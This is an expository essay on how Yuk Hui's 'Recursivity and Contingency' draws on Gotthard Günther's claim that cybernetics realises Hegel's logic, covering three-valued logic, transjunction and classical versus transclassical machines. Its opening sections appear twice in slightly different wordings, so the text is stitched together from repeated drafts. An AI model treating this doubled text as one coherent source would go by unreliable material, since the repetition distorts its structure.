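# Yuk Hui's Use of Gotthard Günther in "Recursivity and Contingency"

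## What did Gotthard Günther claim about Hegel, logic and machines?

In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui traces the idea of processes that loop back on themselves from German idealism to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The book returns to Gotthard Günther (1900–1984), a German-American philosopher and logician, and builds on his argument from the 1950s that cybernetics gives technical form to the logic of G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831).

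Günther was a pastor's son from Silesia. Kronthaler (2014), a short introduction to Günther and his best-known book, outlines his career. He took his doctorate in Berlin in 1933 with a dissertation on Hegel's logic and became assistant to the philosopher Arnold Gehlen in Leipzig in 1935. His wife, who was Jewish, had left Germany in 1933 after losing the right to practise her profession. Günther followed her to Italy in 1937, and the couple reached the United States in 1940 by way of South Africa. There he held a research grant at Harvard, used science fiction as a first outlet for his ideas about logic, and corresponded with the logician Kurt Gödel. He expanded guest lectures given at Hamburg in the winter of 1955–56 into *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (1957), "The Consciousness of Machines". A second edition, about twice as long, appeared in 1963. By then he had joined the Biological Computer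 Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster directed. In the 1963 preface, Günther thanks von Foerster for his often sharp criticism and says that without it he would have generalised his logic more slowly or not at all.

### Cybernetics and feedback

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the new field widely known with his book *Cybernetics*. Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, dates the book to 1948 and the founding of the Illinois laboratory to 1958. The field's central idea is feedback, in which a system uses information about its output to adjust its next action. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room has warmed up. A body that sweats when it is hot and shivers when it is cold works the same way, and Wiener thought that one theory could cover both.

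Second-order cybernetics, the later form of the field, studies systems that observe and organise themselves. Someone who describes a thermostat is also a system with feedback, and a complete description has to include the describer. Kronthaler associates this turn with von Foerster and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and credits Günther with some influence on it. He also thinks Günther went well beyond them, because they kept the ordinary logic that Günther wanted to replace.

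### From two components to three

Ordinary logic is two-valued, meaning that every statement is either true or false. In his 1962 paper *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations*, Günther wrote that a "system of logic is a formalization of an ontology", or a theory of what there is. If he is right, a two-valued logic implies a world with two components, and anyone who finds a third component needs another logic. Most logicians instead regard two-valuedness as a rule about statements that leaves open what the world contains.

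Günther sets out to find one in the first part of the 1957 book. He equates the positive value with the object, the thing that simply is, and the negative value with the subject, the thinking that sets itself apart from the thing. The law of excluded middle then means that whatever does not belong on one side belongs on the other. He supports the equation with a symmetry of the propositional calculus. If we replace every statement by its negation and every "and" by "or", the system keeps its structure, as in the rule that "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "not p or not q". The two halves mirror each other like left and right, with no degrees between them. Günther sees in this the formal expression of an old metaphysical doctrine, that thought and being are fundamentally the same and appear as opposites only in experience. The doctrine likewise allows no degrees between subject and object.

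Günther quotes Wiener's remark that "Information is information, not matter or energy" and adds that information is not mind or subjectivity either. He expects most readers to accept the first claim but find the second harder. Memory, learning, decision and the pursuit of goals had always counted as signs of an inner life, but engineers had begun to build devices that did some of these things. Günther took this as decisive, because he held that whatever people can repeat in a model and construct is not spiritual. Such a device cannot be a mere thing either, since it processes messages. He therefore places a third component between object and subject, which he calls the reflection process, or simply process.

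Günther's new boundary narrows only the concept of the subject. The concept of the object stays as it was, and two-valued logic remains fully valid wherever only objects are in question. In his view, what earlier philosophers called subjectivity was two things, a process that engineers can reproduce and an inwardness that they cannot. Machines can grow ever more like minds, and people can turn ever more of their own thinking into mechanism, with no finite limit in either direction, but the two movements never meet.

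Günther gives two reasons for keeping the inwardness. The first is that cyberneticians refuse to use any psychological concept until they can show a model of it in a non-living system, which presupposes a conscious being from whom they took the concept. The second, which he borrows from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, resembles Descartes's argument. Someone may convince me that what I saw was an illusion or a dream, but no evidence could convince me that nobody experienced it.

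Ashby's argument does establish that experience exists for the person who has it, but it doesn't show which other systems have it. Only the rule about models excludes machines, and that rule looks more like a definition than a discovery. If whatever a machine can do no longer counts as subjectivity, no machine could ever count as a subject, however it behaved. Günther's earlier step of equating truth with objects and negation with subjects is also doubtful. "There is a thought" and "there is a stone" can both be true in the same sense, and a false statement about stones is still about stones. A logician who rejects the equation can accept everything Günther says about information and still keep a logic with two values.

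### What comes from Hegel

In Hegel, reflection is the movement by which thought relates to something other than itself and returns to itself. Günther divides this movement into three stages. Thought is first absorbed in an object and unaware of itself. Then it notices that it is different from the object. Finally, it grasps the object, itself and the opposition between them together. Hegel calls the completed movement the "reflection-in-itself of the reflection-in-itself-and-other". Günther assigns the stages the values I (the irreflexive object), R (simple reflection) and D (double reflection).

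A logic with these three values contains three two-valued logics, one for each pair. Günther reads the pair I and R as the "It", the world of things, which can now include process as well as bare existence. He reads R and D as the "I", the self as it knows itself from within, and I and D as the "Thou", the other person, whose inner life we acknowledge but encounter only as a fact in the world. He thought this improved on the older logic, which treats "I" and "you" alike as subject and cannot formally express the difference between them.

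Günther's main example is a function that takes two values and returns one of them. It returns R from I and R, D from R and D, and I from I and D, where a linear ranking would give D. The order is therefore circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. In two-valued conjunction, by contrast, the negative value always prevails over the positive, and in disjunction the positive always prevails over the negative. Günther interprets this fixed ranking as the old subordination of thinking to being, and the circle as the formal core of what Hegel called absolute mediation, in which neither being nor thinking finally prevails.

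Günther thought Hegel's project was unfinished. A total reflection containing all three values would need someone to think it, but every thinker in the system is already part of what that reflection contains. Adding a fourth value for an absolute subject raises the same problem, which calls for a fifth, and so on without end. He thought the idealists were wrong to believe that thinking alone could absorb the world. Some of it always resists, and people must deal with that part by acting, that is, by projecting it back into the outer world as technology. Günther calls cybernetics the science that meets the idealist demand for the absolute to close into a circle, because it sets out to make the It reflective too. For him, cybernetics therefore realises Hegel's philosophy and also corrects it, since engineering completes what Hegel could only think.

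Günther also drew on Wiener's argument about the dispute between mechanism and vitalism, the doctrine that living things obey principles of their own. Wiener argued that information is closely tied to entropy, the statistical measure of disorder, so statistical mechanics applies to communicating machines, which share a direction in time with organisms. He concluded that the dispute rested on a badly posed question, and Günther agreed that for cybernetics the essential difference between mechanism and organism disappears.

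### The lever and the brain

Günther's contrast between two kinds of machine is older than the rest of the book. It comes from *Die "zweite" Maschine* ("The 'Second' Machine"), an essay he wrote in 1952 as a commentary on the German translation of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and added to the enlarged edition of 1963. He begins the essay with apes that use sticks and throw stones, and denies that the sticks and stones are tools in the human sense.

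Günther distinguishes classical machines from transclassical ones. Classical machines are modelled on the human arm, have moving parts and deliver physical work. The first is the lever, from which the wheel, the screw and the combustion engine descend. An ape with a stick only has a longer arm, but Günther argues that when a person pushes a bar under a boulder, the proportion between the lever's long and short arms is a piece of intelligence that now works outside the body. The transclassical machine is modelled on the brain. It has no mechanically moving parts and delivers information, which it may use to steer a classical machine.

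The computer is the obvious example of a transclassical machine in later use of the term, but Günther was stricter in 1952. A transformer or a transistor works without moving parts but delivers no information. The calculating machines of the day transformed the information people fed to them but produced none, so they were not yet truly transclassical. He illustrates the difference with a driver in town. The highway code allows the driver to go on green, but the crossing is still full of cars, and the driver has to work out from the scene itself that he should brake. Günther says that producing information in this way requires consciousness. He gives no test for telling production from very elaborate transformation, so his threshold is hard to apply. If a machine braked at the same crossing, it might have met the threshold, or the example might only have been too easy.

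In the main text he also argues from physics that classical causes determine an object completely and leave no room for meaning to guide it, whereas the statistical laws of subatomic physics leave gaps that reflection could fill. I think this is the weakest argument in the book's case.

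## What did Gotthard Günther claim about Hegel, logic and machines?

*Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), by the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui, traces the idea of processes that loop back on themselves from German idealist philosophy into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the 1950s, the German-American philosopher and logician Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) argued that cybernetics gives technical form to the logic of G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), and Hui builds on that claim.

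Günther was a pastor's son from Silesia. Kronthaler (2014), a short introduction to Günther and his best-known book, outlines his career. He took his doctorate in Berlin in 1933 with a dissertation on Hegel's logic and became assistant to the philosopher Arnold Gehlen in Leipzig in 1935. His wife, who was Jewish, had left Germany in 1933 after losing the right to practise her profession. Günther followed her to Italy in 1937, and the couple reached the United States in 1940 by way of South Africa. There he held a research grant at Harvard, used science fiction as a first outlet for his ideas about logic, and corresponded with the logician Kurt Gödel. His guest lectures at Hamburg in the winter of 1955–56 grew into *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"), published in 1957 and reissued in 1963 at about twice the length. By then he had joined the Biological Computer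 Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster directed. In the 1963 preface, Günther thanks von Foerster for criticism, often sharp, without which he would have generalised his logic more slowly or not at all.

### Cybernetics and feedback

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the new field widely known with his book *Cybernetics*. Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, dates the book to 1948 and the founding of the Illinois laboratory to 1958. The central idea is feedback, in which a system uses information about its output to adjust its next action. A thermostat is the usual example. It switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature, and the resulting warmth switches the heating off again. A body regulates its temperature in the same way by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold, and Wiener thought one theory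 could cover both.

Second-order cybernetics, the later form of the field, studies systems that observe and organise themselves. Someone who describes a thermostat is also a system with feedback, and a complete description has to include the describer. Kronthaler associates this turn with von Foerster and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and credits Günther with some influence on it. He also thinks Günther went well beyond them, because observing systems require more than two-valued logic, which Günther wanted to extend.

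### From two components to three

In *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations*, a 1962 paper reissued online in 2004, Günther wrote that a "system of logic is a formalization of an ontology", that is, of a theory of what there is. Most logicians, by contrast, regard two-valued logic as a rule that every statement is either true or false, which leaves open what the world contains. If Günther is right, a two-valued logic formalizes an ontology with two components, and anyone who finds a third component needs another logic.

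In the first part of the 1957 book, Günther looks for one. He equates the positive value with the object, the thing that simply is, and the negative value with the subject, the thinking that sets itself apart from the thing. The law of excluded middle then means that whatever does not belong on one side belongs on the other. He supports the equation with a symmetry of the propositional calculus. Replacing every statement with its negation and every "and" with "or" preserves the structure of the system, as in the rule that "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "not p or not q". The two halves mirror each other like left and right. Günther sees this symmetry as the formal expression of an old metaphysical doctrine, that thought and being are at bottom the same and appear as opposites only in experience. The doctrine allows no degrees between subject and object, just as there are none between left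 and right.

Günther quotes Wiener's remark that "Information is information, not matter or energy", and adds that information is not mind or subjectivity either. He expects most readers to accept Wiener's claim but find his own harder to accept. Memory, learning, decision and the pursuit of goals had always counted as signs of an inner life, but engineers had begun to build devices that did some of these things. Günther concludes that whatever people can repeat in a model and construct is not spiritual. It is not a mere thing either, since it produces and carries information. He therefore puts a third component between object and subject, which he calls the reflection process, or simply process.

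Günther's new boundary narrows the concept of the subject but leaves the concept of the object unchanged, and two-valued logic remains fully valid wherever only objects are in question. For Günther, what earlier philosophers called subjectivity is two things, a process that engineers can reproduce and an inwardness that they cannot. Machines can grow ever more like minds, and people can turn ever more of their own thinking into mechanism, both without finite limit, but the two movements never meet.

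Günther gives two reasons for keeping the inwardness. First, cyberneticians refuse to use any psychological concept until they can show a model of it in a non-living system, and this rule presupposes a conscious being from whom they took the concept. Second, he borrows an argument from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby that resembles one made by Descartes. Evidence may convince people that what they saw was an illusion or a dream, but it could not convince them that nobody had the experience.

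Ashby's argument shows that experience exists for the person who has it, though it leaves open which other systems have it. The rule about models excludes machines, but it looks more like a definition than a discovery. If whatever a machine can do no longer counts as subjectivity, no machine could ever count as a subject, however it behaved. Günther's earlier step of equating truth with objects and negation with subjects is also a problem. "There is a thought" and "there is a stone" can both be true in the same sense, and a false statement about stones is still about stones. A logician who rejects that step can accept everything Günther says about information and keep a two-valued logic.

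### What comes from Hegel

In Hegel, reflection is the movement by which thought relates to something other than itself and returns to itself. Günther divides this movement into three stages. First, thought is absorbed in an object and unaware of itself. Then it notices itself as different from the object. Finally, it grasps that difference, and so considers the object, itself and their opposition together. Günther assigns a value to each stage: I for the irreflexive object, R for simple reflection, and D for double reflection.

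A logic with these three values contains three two-valued logics, one for each pair. Günther reads the pair I and R as the It, the world of things, which can now include process as well as bare existence. He reads R and D as the self as it knows itself from within, and I and D as the Thou, the other person, whose inner life we acknowledge but encounter only as a fact in the world. He considered this a real improvement on the older logic, which treats "I" and "you" both simply as subject and cannot formally express the difference between them.

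Günther's main example is a function that takes two values and returns one of them. From I and R it returns R, from R and D it returns D, and from D and I it returns I. The values therefore rank in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. In two-valued logic the ranking is fixed, since conjunction returns the negative value whenever the two values differ, and disjunction returns the positive. Günther sees the fixed ranking as the old subordination of thinking to being, and the circle as Hegel's "absolute" self-mediation of thought, in which neither being nor thinking ranks above the other.

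Günther thought Hegel's project was incomplete. A total reflection containing all three values would need someone to think it, but every thinker the system provides for is already one of its contents. Adding a fourth value for an absolute subject raises the same question again, which calls for a fifth, and so on. Günther held that the idealists were wrong to believe that thinking alone could absorb the world. Something always resists reflection, and people must deal with it by acting, which means projecting it back into the outer world as technology. For Günther, cybernetics therefore both realises Hegel and corrects him, in that the engineer carries out what the philosopher could only think. He calls cybernetics the science that meets the idealist demand for the absolute to close into a circle, because it sets out to make the It reflective too.

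Günther also followed Wiener on the dispute between mechanism and vitalism, the doctrine that living things obey principles of their own. Wiener argued that because information is closely tied to entropy, the statistical measure of disorder, a communicating machine falls under statistical mechanics and has a direction in time, as an organism does. He concluded that the dispute rested on a badly posed question, and Günther agreed that the essential difference between mechanism and organism disappears in cybernetics.

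### The lever and the brain

Günther drew the contrast between two kinds of machine in *Die "zweite" Maschine* ("The 'Second' Machine"), an essay he wrote in 1952 as a commentary for the German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. He added it to his own book in 1963, and it is older than the rest of that book. He begins with apes that use sticks and throw stones, and denies that the sticks and stones are tools in the human sense.

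Günther argues that a bar used to lever up a boulder differs from a stick that lengthens an ape's arm, because the proportion between the lever's long and short arms is a piece of intelligence that works outside the body. He classes both the lever and the car engine as classical machines, which have moving parts, deliver physical work and are modelled on the human arm. A transclassical machine is modelled on the brain. It has no mechanically moving parts and delivers information, which it may use to steer a classical machine.

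In 1952 Günther held that even the calculating machines of the day, the obvious candidates, were not yet truly transclassical, because they transformed the information people fed to them without producing any. He explains the difference with a driver at a green light. The highway code lets the driver go, but the crossing is still full of cars, and the driver has to gather from the scene itself that braking is right. Günther holds that producing information in this way requires consciousness. He gives no test for telling production from very elaborate transformation, so his threshold is hard to apply. A machine that braked at the same crossing might meet the threshold, or might only show that the example was too easy.

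In the main text, Günther appeals to physics to explain how matter could do this. He argues that classical causes determine an object completely and leave no room for meaning to guide it, whereas the statistical laws of the subatomic world leave gaps that reflection could fill. This part of his argument is weak, because engineers design digital switches to behave as predictably as possible, and a computer follows a rule through its causes, with no gap between them.

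### Consciousness without a self

Günther's claims about machines depend on a distinction between consciousness and self-consciousness, which the title of his book obscures. He uses "consciousness" for awareness that has some content, and "self-consciousness" for awareness that also refers back to the one who has it. In the 1952 essay, he argues that consciousness can occur without self-consciousness. His example is people waking from chloroform, who become aware of contents before they regain the sense of being someone. He says newborn children, and probably animals, are also conscious without being self-conscious.

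Günther holds that a machine can never be self-conscious, but he finds no logical reason why it could not have simple consciousness, though the technology of his time was nowhere near achieving this. A machine with simple consciousness would have the dim awareness of an animal or an infant, yet it could still solve problems in calculus. Its "I", if it can be said to have one, would lie outside it, in the mind of its designer.

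The argument for the ban comes from the theory of formal languages, particularly the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. Describing a language exactly requires a richer language, called a metalanguage. The designer of a thinking machine must describe the language in which it thinks, and so must work in a metalanguage. But a language with words such as "I" and "self" is already of the highest type, so the designer has no metalanguage in which to describe it. Günther believes consciousness can be defined one level down, in terms of matter, energy and information alone, which leaves the highest level free for the designer.

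The argument assumes that a builder must specify everything the machine will be able to think. But children acquire the concept of a self without their parents first writing it out. Tarski's hierarchy restricts only what one can define in a language, not what can come about without a definition. So the argument would not apply to a machine that learned its words from use, and Günther himself says that existing machines have the beginnings of a capacity to learn.

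Günther is more guarded about machine consciousness in his 1957 text, where he calls the machine's state an analogy of consciousness. He takes the idea from Christian metaphysics, in which human consciousness is an analogy of God's. Like people in relation to their creator, the machine would be infinitely distant from its maker yet able to respond to meanings as well as to physical pushes. Its behaviour would put observers under psychological pressure to call it conscious, though it would not be conscious in the sense that they are.

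### A logic that can refuse a choice

By 1962 Günther wanted a logic built for this purpose. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had already introduced a third truth value around 1920, and later infinitely many, but according to Günther he found no philosophical meaning for the finite systems with more than three values. Günther blamed the old ontology. He wrote that using many-valued logic only on the world as the Greeks conceived it was like buying a Ferrari for trips to the supermarket. Łukasiewicz put his new values between true and false, as Kronthaler explains, while Günther put his outside the pair.

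Transjunction does this. Like conjunction ("and"), it takes two statements, but when their values differ it accepts neither value. The number 3 stands for rejecting the whole choice between T (true) and F (false).

| Inputs | TT | TF | FT | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | T | F | F | F |
| Transjunction | T | 3 | 3 | F |

We can also compare the operations by which places hold the same value, regardless of what the values are. Conjunction then has the pattern *abbb*, with one place different and the other three alike. Transjunction has the pattern *abbc*, which two values cannot produce because it needs three different entries.

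There are 15 such patterns. With one kind of entry, the only pattern for four places is *aaaa*. With two kinds there are seven: four in which one place differs from the other three, and three in which the places split two and two. With three kinds there are six, because one pair of places must match and there are six possible pairs. With four kinds there is only *abcd*. Two-valued logic can form the eight patterns that have one or two kinds of entry. (Its sixteen truth tables give the same figure, since exchanging T and F throughout sorts them into eight pairs.) Each of the remaining seven patterns must contain at least one entry that is neither T nor F.

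A two-valued table cannot directly express some ways of combining two statements, and the exact number of missing patterns can be counted. Günther also gives a precise form to an idea that sounds vague in Hegel, stepping back from a choice instead of picking one of the options. This is useful for a theory of subjects because people sometimes reject a question instead of answering it.

None of this yields a machine that reflects. If we write 1 for T and 0 for F, adding the two inputs gives 2, 1, 1, 0, which is exactly the transjunction pattern. Every computer contains circuits that perform this addition, built from two-valued switches with two output wires instead of one. Ordinary hardware can therefore compute the table, and nobody would call an adding circuit a subject. The table's four entries also don't settle whether the third value lies between the other two, as 1 lies between 0 and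 2, or outside them, as Günther intends. That depends on the interpretation. Reflection in Günther's sense would require a system to treat its relation to an object as a further object, and the table has no entry for the system that computes it.

Günther's case for reflection in machines therefore rests on his ontology. He begins with human self-awareness because he thinks that what holds for it will also hold for simpler systems, but not the reverse. He also states in the paper's introduction, before presenting any of the new logic, that elementary features of self-reflection are already recognisable in very primitive, inanimate systems. One can doubt this claim without contradicting the tables.

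## How does "Recursivity and Contingency" use Günther?

Hui came to these questions from programming. In *Rekursywność i przygodność*, the Polish translation of the book, Hui (2022) recalls studying computer engineering in Hong Kong and finding recursion almost magical, because a few lines of code with strange loops could carry out a complicated process.

In programming, a function is recursive when its definition refers to the function itself. An example is f(x) = f(x − 1) + a, where f(0) = 0 and a = 3. To calculate f(4), the computer needs f(3), which requires f(2), and so on down to f(0), which is given. It then works back up, adding 3 each time, so f(1) is 3, f(2) is 6, f(3) is 9 and f(4) is 12. Without the starting value, the recursion would never end.

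Anyone who knows this function's rule and starting value can predict every step, and every run is the same. Hui uses "recursivity" more broadly. In an interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (Lovink 2019), he calls it "a general term for looping" and compares it to a spiral, in which every loop differs from the one before as the process moves towards an end, closed or open. Lovink also quotes the book's definition, in which a process determines what it is by looping back on itself, but "every movement is open to contingency", and this contingency makes each movement singular.

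Contingency is what happens but need not have happened. The critic Ekin Erkan's review of the book, *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown* (2020), quotes a narrower definition from Hui, the "least probable or improbable". A coin landing heads fits only the first definition, because it need not have happened but is not improbable. The narrower definition is close to information theory, in which the engineer Claude Shannon measured the information in an event by how unlikely it is. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit, and an event with a probability of 1/1024 carries ten. Rarer events therefore provide more information to a system that can use it.

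Hui says that a recursive system needs contingency because contingency enriches it and allows it to develop, and he gives living organisms and machine learning as examples. He contrasts these with machines that have linear causes, such as clocks and steam engines, which an unexpected event may bring to a halt. If a gear in a watch loses its teeth, for example, the hands stop. A thermostat can compensate for an open window, but its setting and its rule stay the same, so feedback alone falls short of recursivity in Hui's full sense. A spam filter that learns does change its rule. When a new kind of junk message gets through and the user marks it, the filter changes the weight it gives to certain words and classifies later messages differently.

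### From Kant's judgement to Hegel's concept

Hui begins his history with Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant distinguished between applying a rule one already has and reflective judgement, which starts from a particular case and has to look for the rule. Hui reads this search as a loop, in which thought moves from the particular to the universal without a law laid down in advance. Kant needed reflective judgement to make sense of organisms, whose parts exist through and for one another. He contrasted them with a watch, in which one part moves another but does not produce it, and which cannot replace a missing part.

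According to Hui, Kant made the organic a condition of philosophy, so that any later philosophy had to be organized like an organism. J. G. Fichte, F. W. J. Schelling and Hegel each tried to write such a philosophy. Hui then distinguishes two kinds of organicism. The first is a philosophy of nature, which he associates with Schelling and, in the twentieth century, with Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, and the philosopher A. N. Whitehead. The second, which he calls mechano-organicism, comprises cybernetics and systems theory, which give machines a way of working once thought unique to organisms. Erkan links the first kind to Schelling, whose philosophy of nature leads to organicism in biology, and the second to Hegel, whose logic anticipates cybernetics, in particular second-order cybernetics.

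Hegel suits the machines better because of how his logic treats nature. Frisch (2022), in *Hegel and AGI*, a bachelor's thesis from Rotterdam, reconstructs this part of Hui's argument. Hegel's concept, called the Notion in older translations, is the movement by which reason develops. Hui describes it as "a recursive process that arrives at itself as a comprehension of itself" and of its other. The concept moves into something that seems foreign, finds its own rational structure there and returns with more than it had. Frisch illustrates this with self-consciousness in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. A person discovers that she is an object in someone else's eyes, and from then on her idea of herself includes the other's view of her.

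Nature is a harder case, because so much of it seems to have no reason. Hui discusses Wilhelm Traugott Krug, a contemporary of Hegel who challenged the idealists to deduce the pen he was writing with. Hegel did not think philosophy had to do this. He granted that nature contains much that concepts do not determine, but he gave this disorder a place in his system as a stage that reason has to pass through. On Hui's reading, nature is then grounded in the concept and no longer in itself. Hui calls this the death of nature and thinks Hegel's logic requires it.

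Hegel's concept returns to itself through its other. A cybernetic machine has feedback, so it too determines itself through something that it is not. If the form is the same, cybernetics realises Hegel's logic in machines. In his afterword to the Polish edition, the philosopher Michał Krzykawski describes this claim as Hui's development of Günther's analyses. He adds that the philosophical formalisation came before the technical system, as if too early. Hui goes further in a sentence that Frisch quotes, where he paraphrases Hegel and suggests that mechano-organicism may be "the new form of the absolute spirit of our epoch". For Hegel, absolute spirit is the stage at which spirit knows itself, through art, religion and philosophy.

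The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared form to a realisation. A reply to Hui in e-flux (2026) distinguishes recursive functions from feedback, and both from recurrent neural activity, in which an earlier state influences a later one. The reply argues that structures can correspond across logic, physiology and computing without the processes sharing one essence, and that greater formal power need not bring a machine closer to reflection.

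Hui has a reasonable answer for part of his claim. He describes recursivity as a break in epistemology, a change in how people explain things. Such a break requires only that engineers now explain machines by the kind of loop that Kant and Hegel used to explain organisms and minds, whatever the loops are made of. The answer doesn't cover absolute spirit, which for Hegel is spirit's knowledge of itself and more than a way of explaining things.

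### Thirteen pages

Günther takes up little of the book. The index of the Polish edition lists him on 13 of roughly 270 pages of Hui's main text, compared with 19 for Gödel, 37 for Wiener, 60 for Hegel and 64 for the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon. Ten of Günther's 13 pages are in the second chapter, "Logic and Contingency", with one each in the introduction, the chapter on Simondon and the closing section. When Hui summarised the first two chapters for Lovink, he named Kant, Schelling, Hegel, Wiener and Gödel, but not Günther. Erkan's review explains the link between Hegel and cybernetics without mentioning Günther.

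Where Günther appears in the book matters more than how many pages he gets. His name comes up most often between pages 118 and 123, where Hui moves from Hegel's philosophy of nature to Gödel's recursive functions and the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. Hui uses Günther to connect the two subjects. Few other people could have filled this role, since Günther had both studied Hegel's logic and corresponded with Gödel.

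The index also gives a fair idea of what Hui borrows from Günther. It has entries for two-valued logic, the classical machine and the machine as brain, all on page 122, and it lists Günther on six of the seven pages it gives for self-consciousness. Hui therefore takes up the contrast between the two kinds of machine and the question of what reflection in a machine would be. Under "logic", the index includes Aristotelian, two-valued, Hegelian, modal and symbolic logic, but not many-valued logic, and transjunction has no entry. An index can miss a passing remark, but it would almost certainly include Günther's calculus if Hui's argument relied on it. Hui therefore appears to use the thesis about Hegel but not the new logic.

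This selection fits the book's purpose. In his acknowledgements, Hui says he wants to examine Martin Heidegger's claim that cybernetics marks the culmination of metaphysics and the end of philosophy. When journalists from *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger in 1966 what would come after philosophy, he answered "cybernetics". One of the book's two epigraphs, from Heidegger's notebooks, describes the organic as a mechanical and technological triumph of modernity over nature. Heidegger asserts that cybernetics completes metaphysics more than he argues for it. Günther gives a reason to believe it. If Hegel's logic was the most complete form of metaphysics and engineers can build it, then philosophy has in a sense been carried out. This argument doesn't depend on how many truth values the logic has, so Hui can leave out the tables.

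### One thesis, two verdicts

Günther welcomed the mechanization of thinking, which Hui fears. Mikhailovsky, in a Russian article on *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, contrasts Günther with the German philosophers and sociologists who were pessimistic about technology after the war. Heidegger was the best known of these pessimists, so Hui is combining two thinkers who would have disagreed about what cybernetics was for. On Günther's account, people lose nothing essential when engineers mechanize part of their thinking, because they keep their inwardness, and they also learn which part was mechanical all along.

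The sociologists Vogd and Harth take Günther's ideas further than he did, in a hopeful direction. They imagine artificial intelligences that work on problems nobody can yet solve and create new problems in the process, much as people do. Such machines would be more than a means to an end. They would seem to be subjects of a kind, and people could learn about themselves by talking to them.

Hui expects a system with no outside. He told Lovink that philosophy has to resist the totalising tendency in organic thinking, which he sees at work in technical systems from social credit to the idea of a "superintelligence". In the book's last chapter he relies on Jean-François Lyotard, who criticised the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's systems theory in *The Postmodern Condition*. Krzykawski describes the danger as a logic of eliminating everything external to it, and connects it with new possibilities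 of surveillance.

Frisch says that for Hui a closed system exchanges no information with its environment, and a totalised one has its own rules of growth. Taken literally, the first definition contradicts the rest of the book, because a system that uses contingency has to take in information, and today's systems take in a great deal. Calling them closed makes better sense if it means that they limit what an event can count as. A recommendation service, for example, records every click, including a refusal, and treats each one as evidence about what to recommend next. If a user objects to having her choices predicted, the service can only treat her objection as more data.

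Günther's position does not support the fear in this form. He held that something always resists reflection and that any attempt to complete reflection requires a further logical value, so his loop never takes in everything. Hui borrows the claim that cybernetics realises Hegel, but not Günther's reasons for thinking that it cannot do so completely. Hui may still be right about the machines, but he needs his own grounds for the claim.

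### Does cybernetics realise Hegel's logic?

It seems odd to credit Günther with the view that digital computers embody Hegel's logic. He spent much of his career arguing that two-valued logic could not express reflection, and these computers are made of two-valued switches, so they embody the logic he wanted to go beyond.

The best reply is that Günther went beyond two-valued logic to make Hegel's logic precise enough to build into a machine. His third value stands for a stage of Hegelian reflection that he thought two-valued logic couldn't express. The use of two-valued switches doesn't settle the matter either, since two-valued hardware can compute a three-valued truth table. In this sense, "cybernetics realises Hegel's logic" is a fair summary of what Günther took to be the aim of cybernetics.

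It is less fair as a summary of what Günther thought it had done. In 1952 he denied that the calculating machines of the day were truly transclassical, and he never allowed that a machine could be self-conscious. Hui presents Günther's programme as a diagnosis of the present. He has better evidence than Günther had, because a system that rewrites its own rule after an error is closer to Hegel's returning concept than a calculator was. But the phrase about absolute spirit implies self-knowledge, the one thing Günther denied to machines on principle. Hui could reply that he is describing an epoch, including its people and institutions as well as its devices, and that the people supply the self-knowledge. This is probably the most charitable reading of a sentence that he qualifies with "maybe".

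### Ng's open Hegel

The other objection concerns Hegel. The philosopher Karen Ng argues in *Hegel's Concept of Life* (2020) that life is constitutive of his logic. As Frisch explains her view, a living thing must distinguish itself from other things to be its own cause. This first distinction makes it possible for things to count as reasons, and logic depends on that. Frisch also cites a review by Gerard Gentry, who thinks that Ng's naturalism gives logic a lower priority in Hegel's system than it usually has. Frisch concludes that nature can change the logic, just as the logic can change nature. If so, the system has an outside, and Hegel did not need the death of nature.

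Hui can reply, as Frisch anticipates, that making life a category of logic is the kind of absorption he has in mind. The logic's dependence on life at the beginning also doesn't guarantee that it is open at the end. A state may owe its existence to its citizens and still give them no say in how it runs. To defeat this reply, a defender of Ng would have to show that living things can keep correcting the logic after life has become one of its categories. Gentry's remark about priority suggests this but doesn't establish it.

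Frisch also complains that Hui ignores rival interpretations of Hegel, which is partly unfair. Ng's book appeared a year after Hui's. According to the index, Hui's chapter on Hegel mentions Dieter Henrich, Bernard Mabille and Stephen Houlgate, who have all written about contingency in Hegel's work. The complaint is fairer in the case of Jean-Luc Nancy, who reads Hegel as a restless thinker with no finished system. Nancy appears only in the last chapter of Hui's book, long after the discussion of Hegel's logic.

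If Ng is right, her argument weakens Hui's genealogy more than his politics. His worry about scoring and prediction rests on what those systems do to people, so it does not depend on Hegel. But if Hegel's logic is open to life and the technical system is closed to it, then the system does not realise Hegel's logic. Hui then has to give up either the claim that the system is closed or the claim that it descends from Hegel.

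## How did Hui bring Günther into debates on AI and technodiversity?

Hui kept citing Günther after 2019, sometimes in only a sentence. The important text for the debate about AI is a June 2023 essay on ChatGPT, where Hui uses Günther to explain what kind of intelligence machines have. In other writings from these years he makes many of the same points by drawing on other thinkers, which gives some idea of how much he needs Günther.

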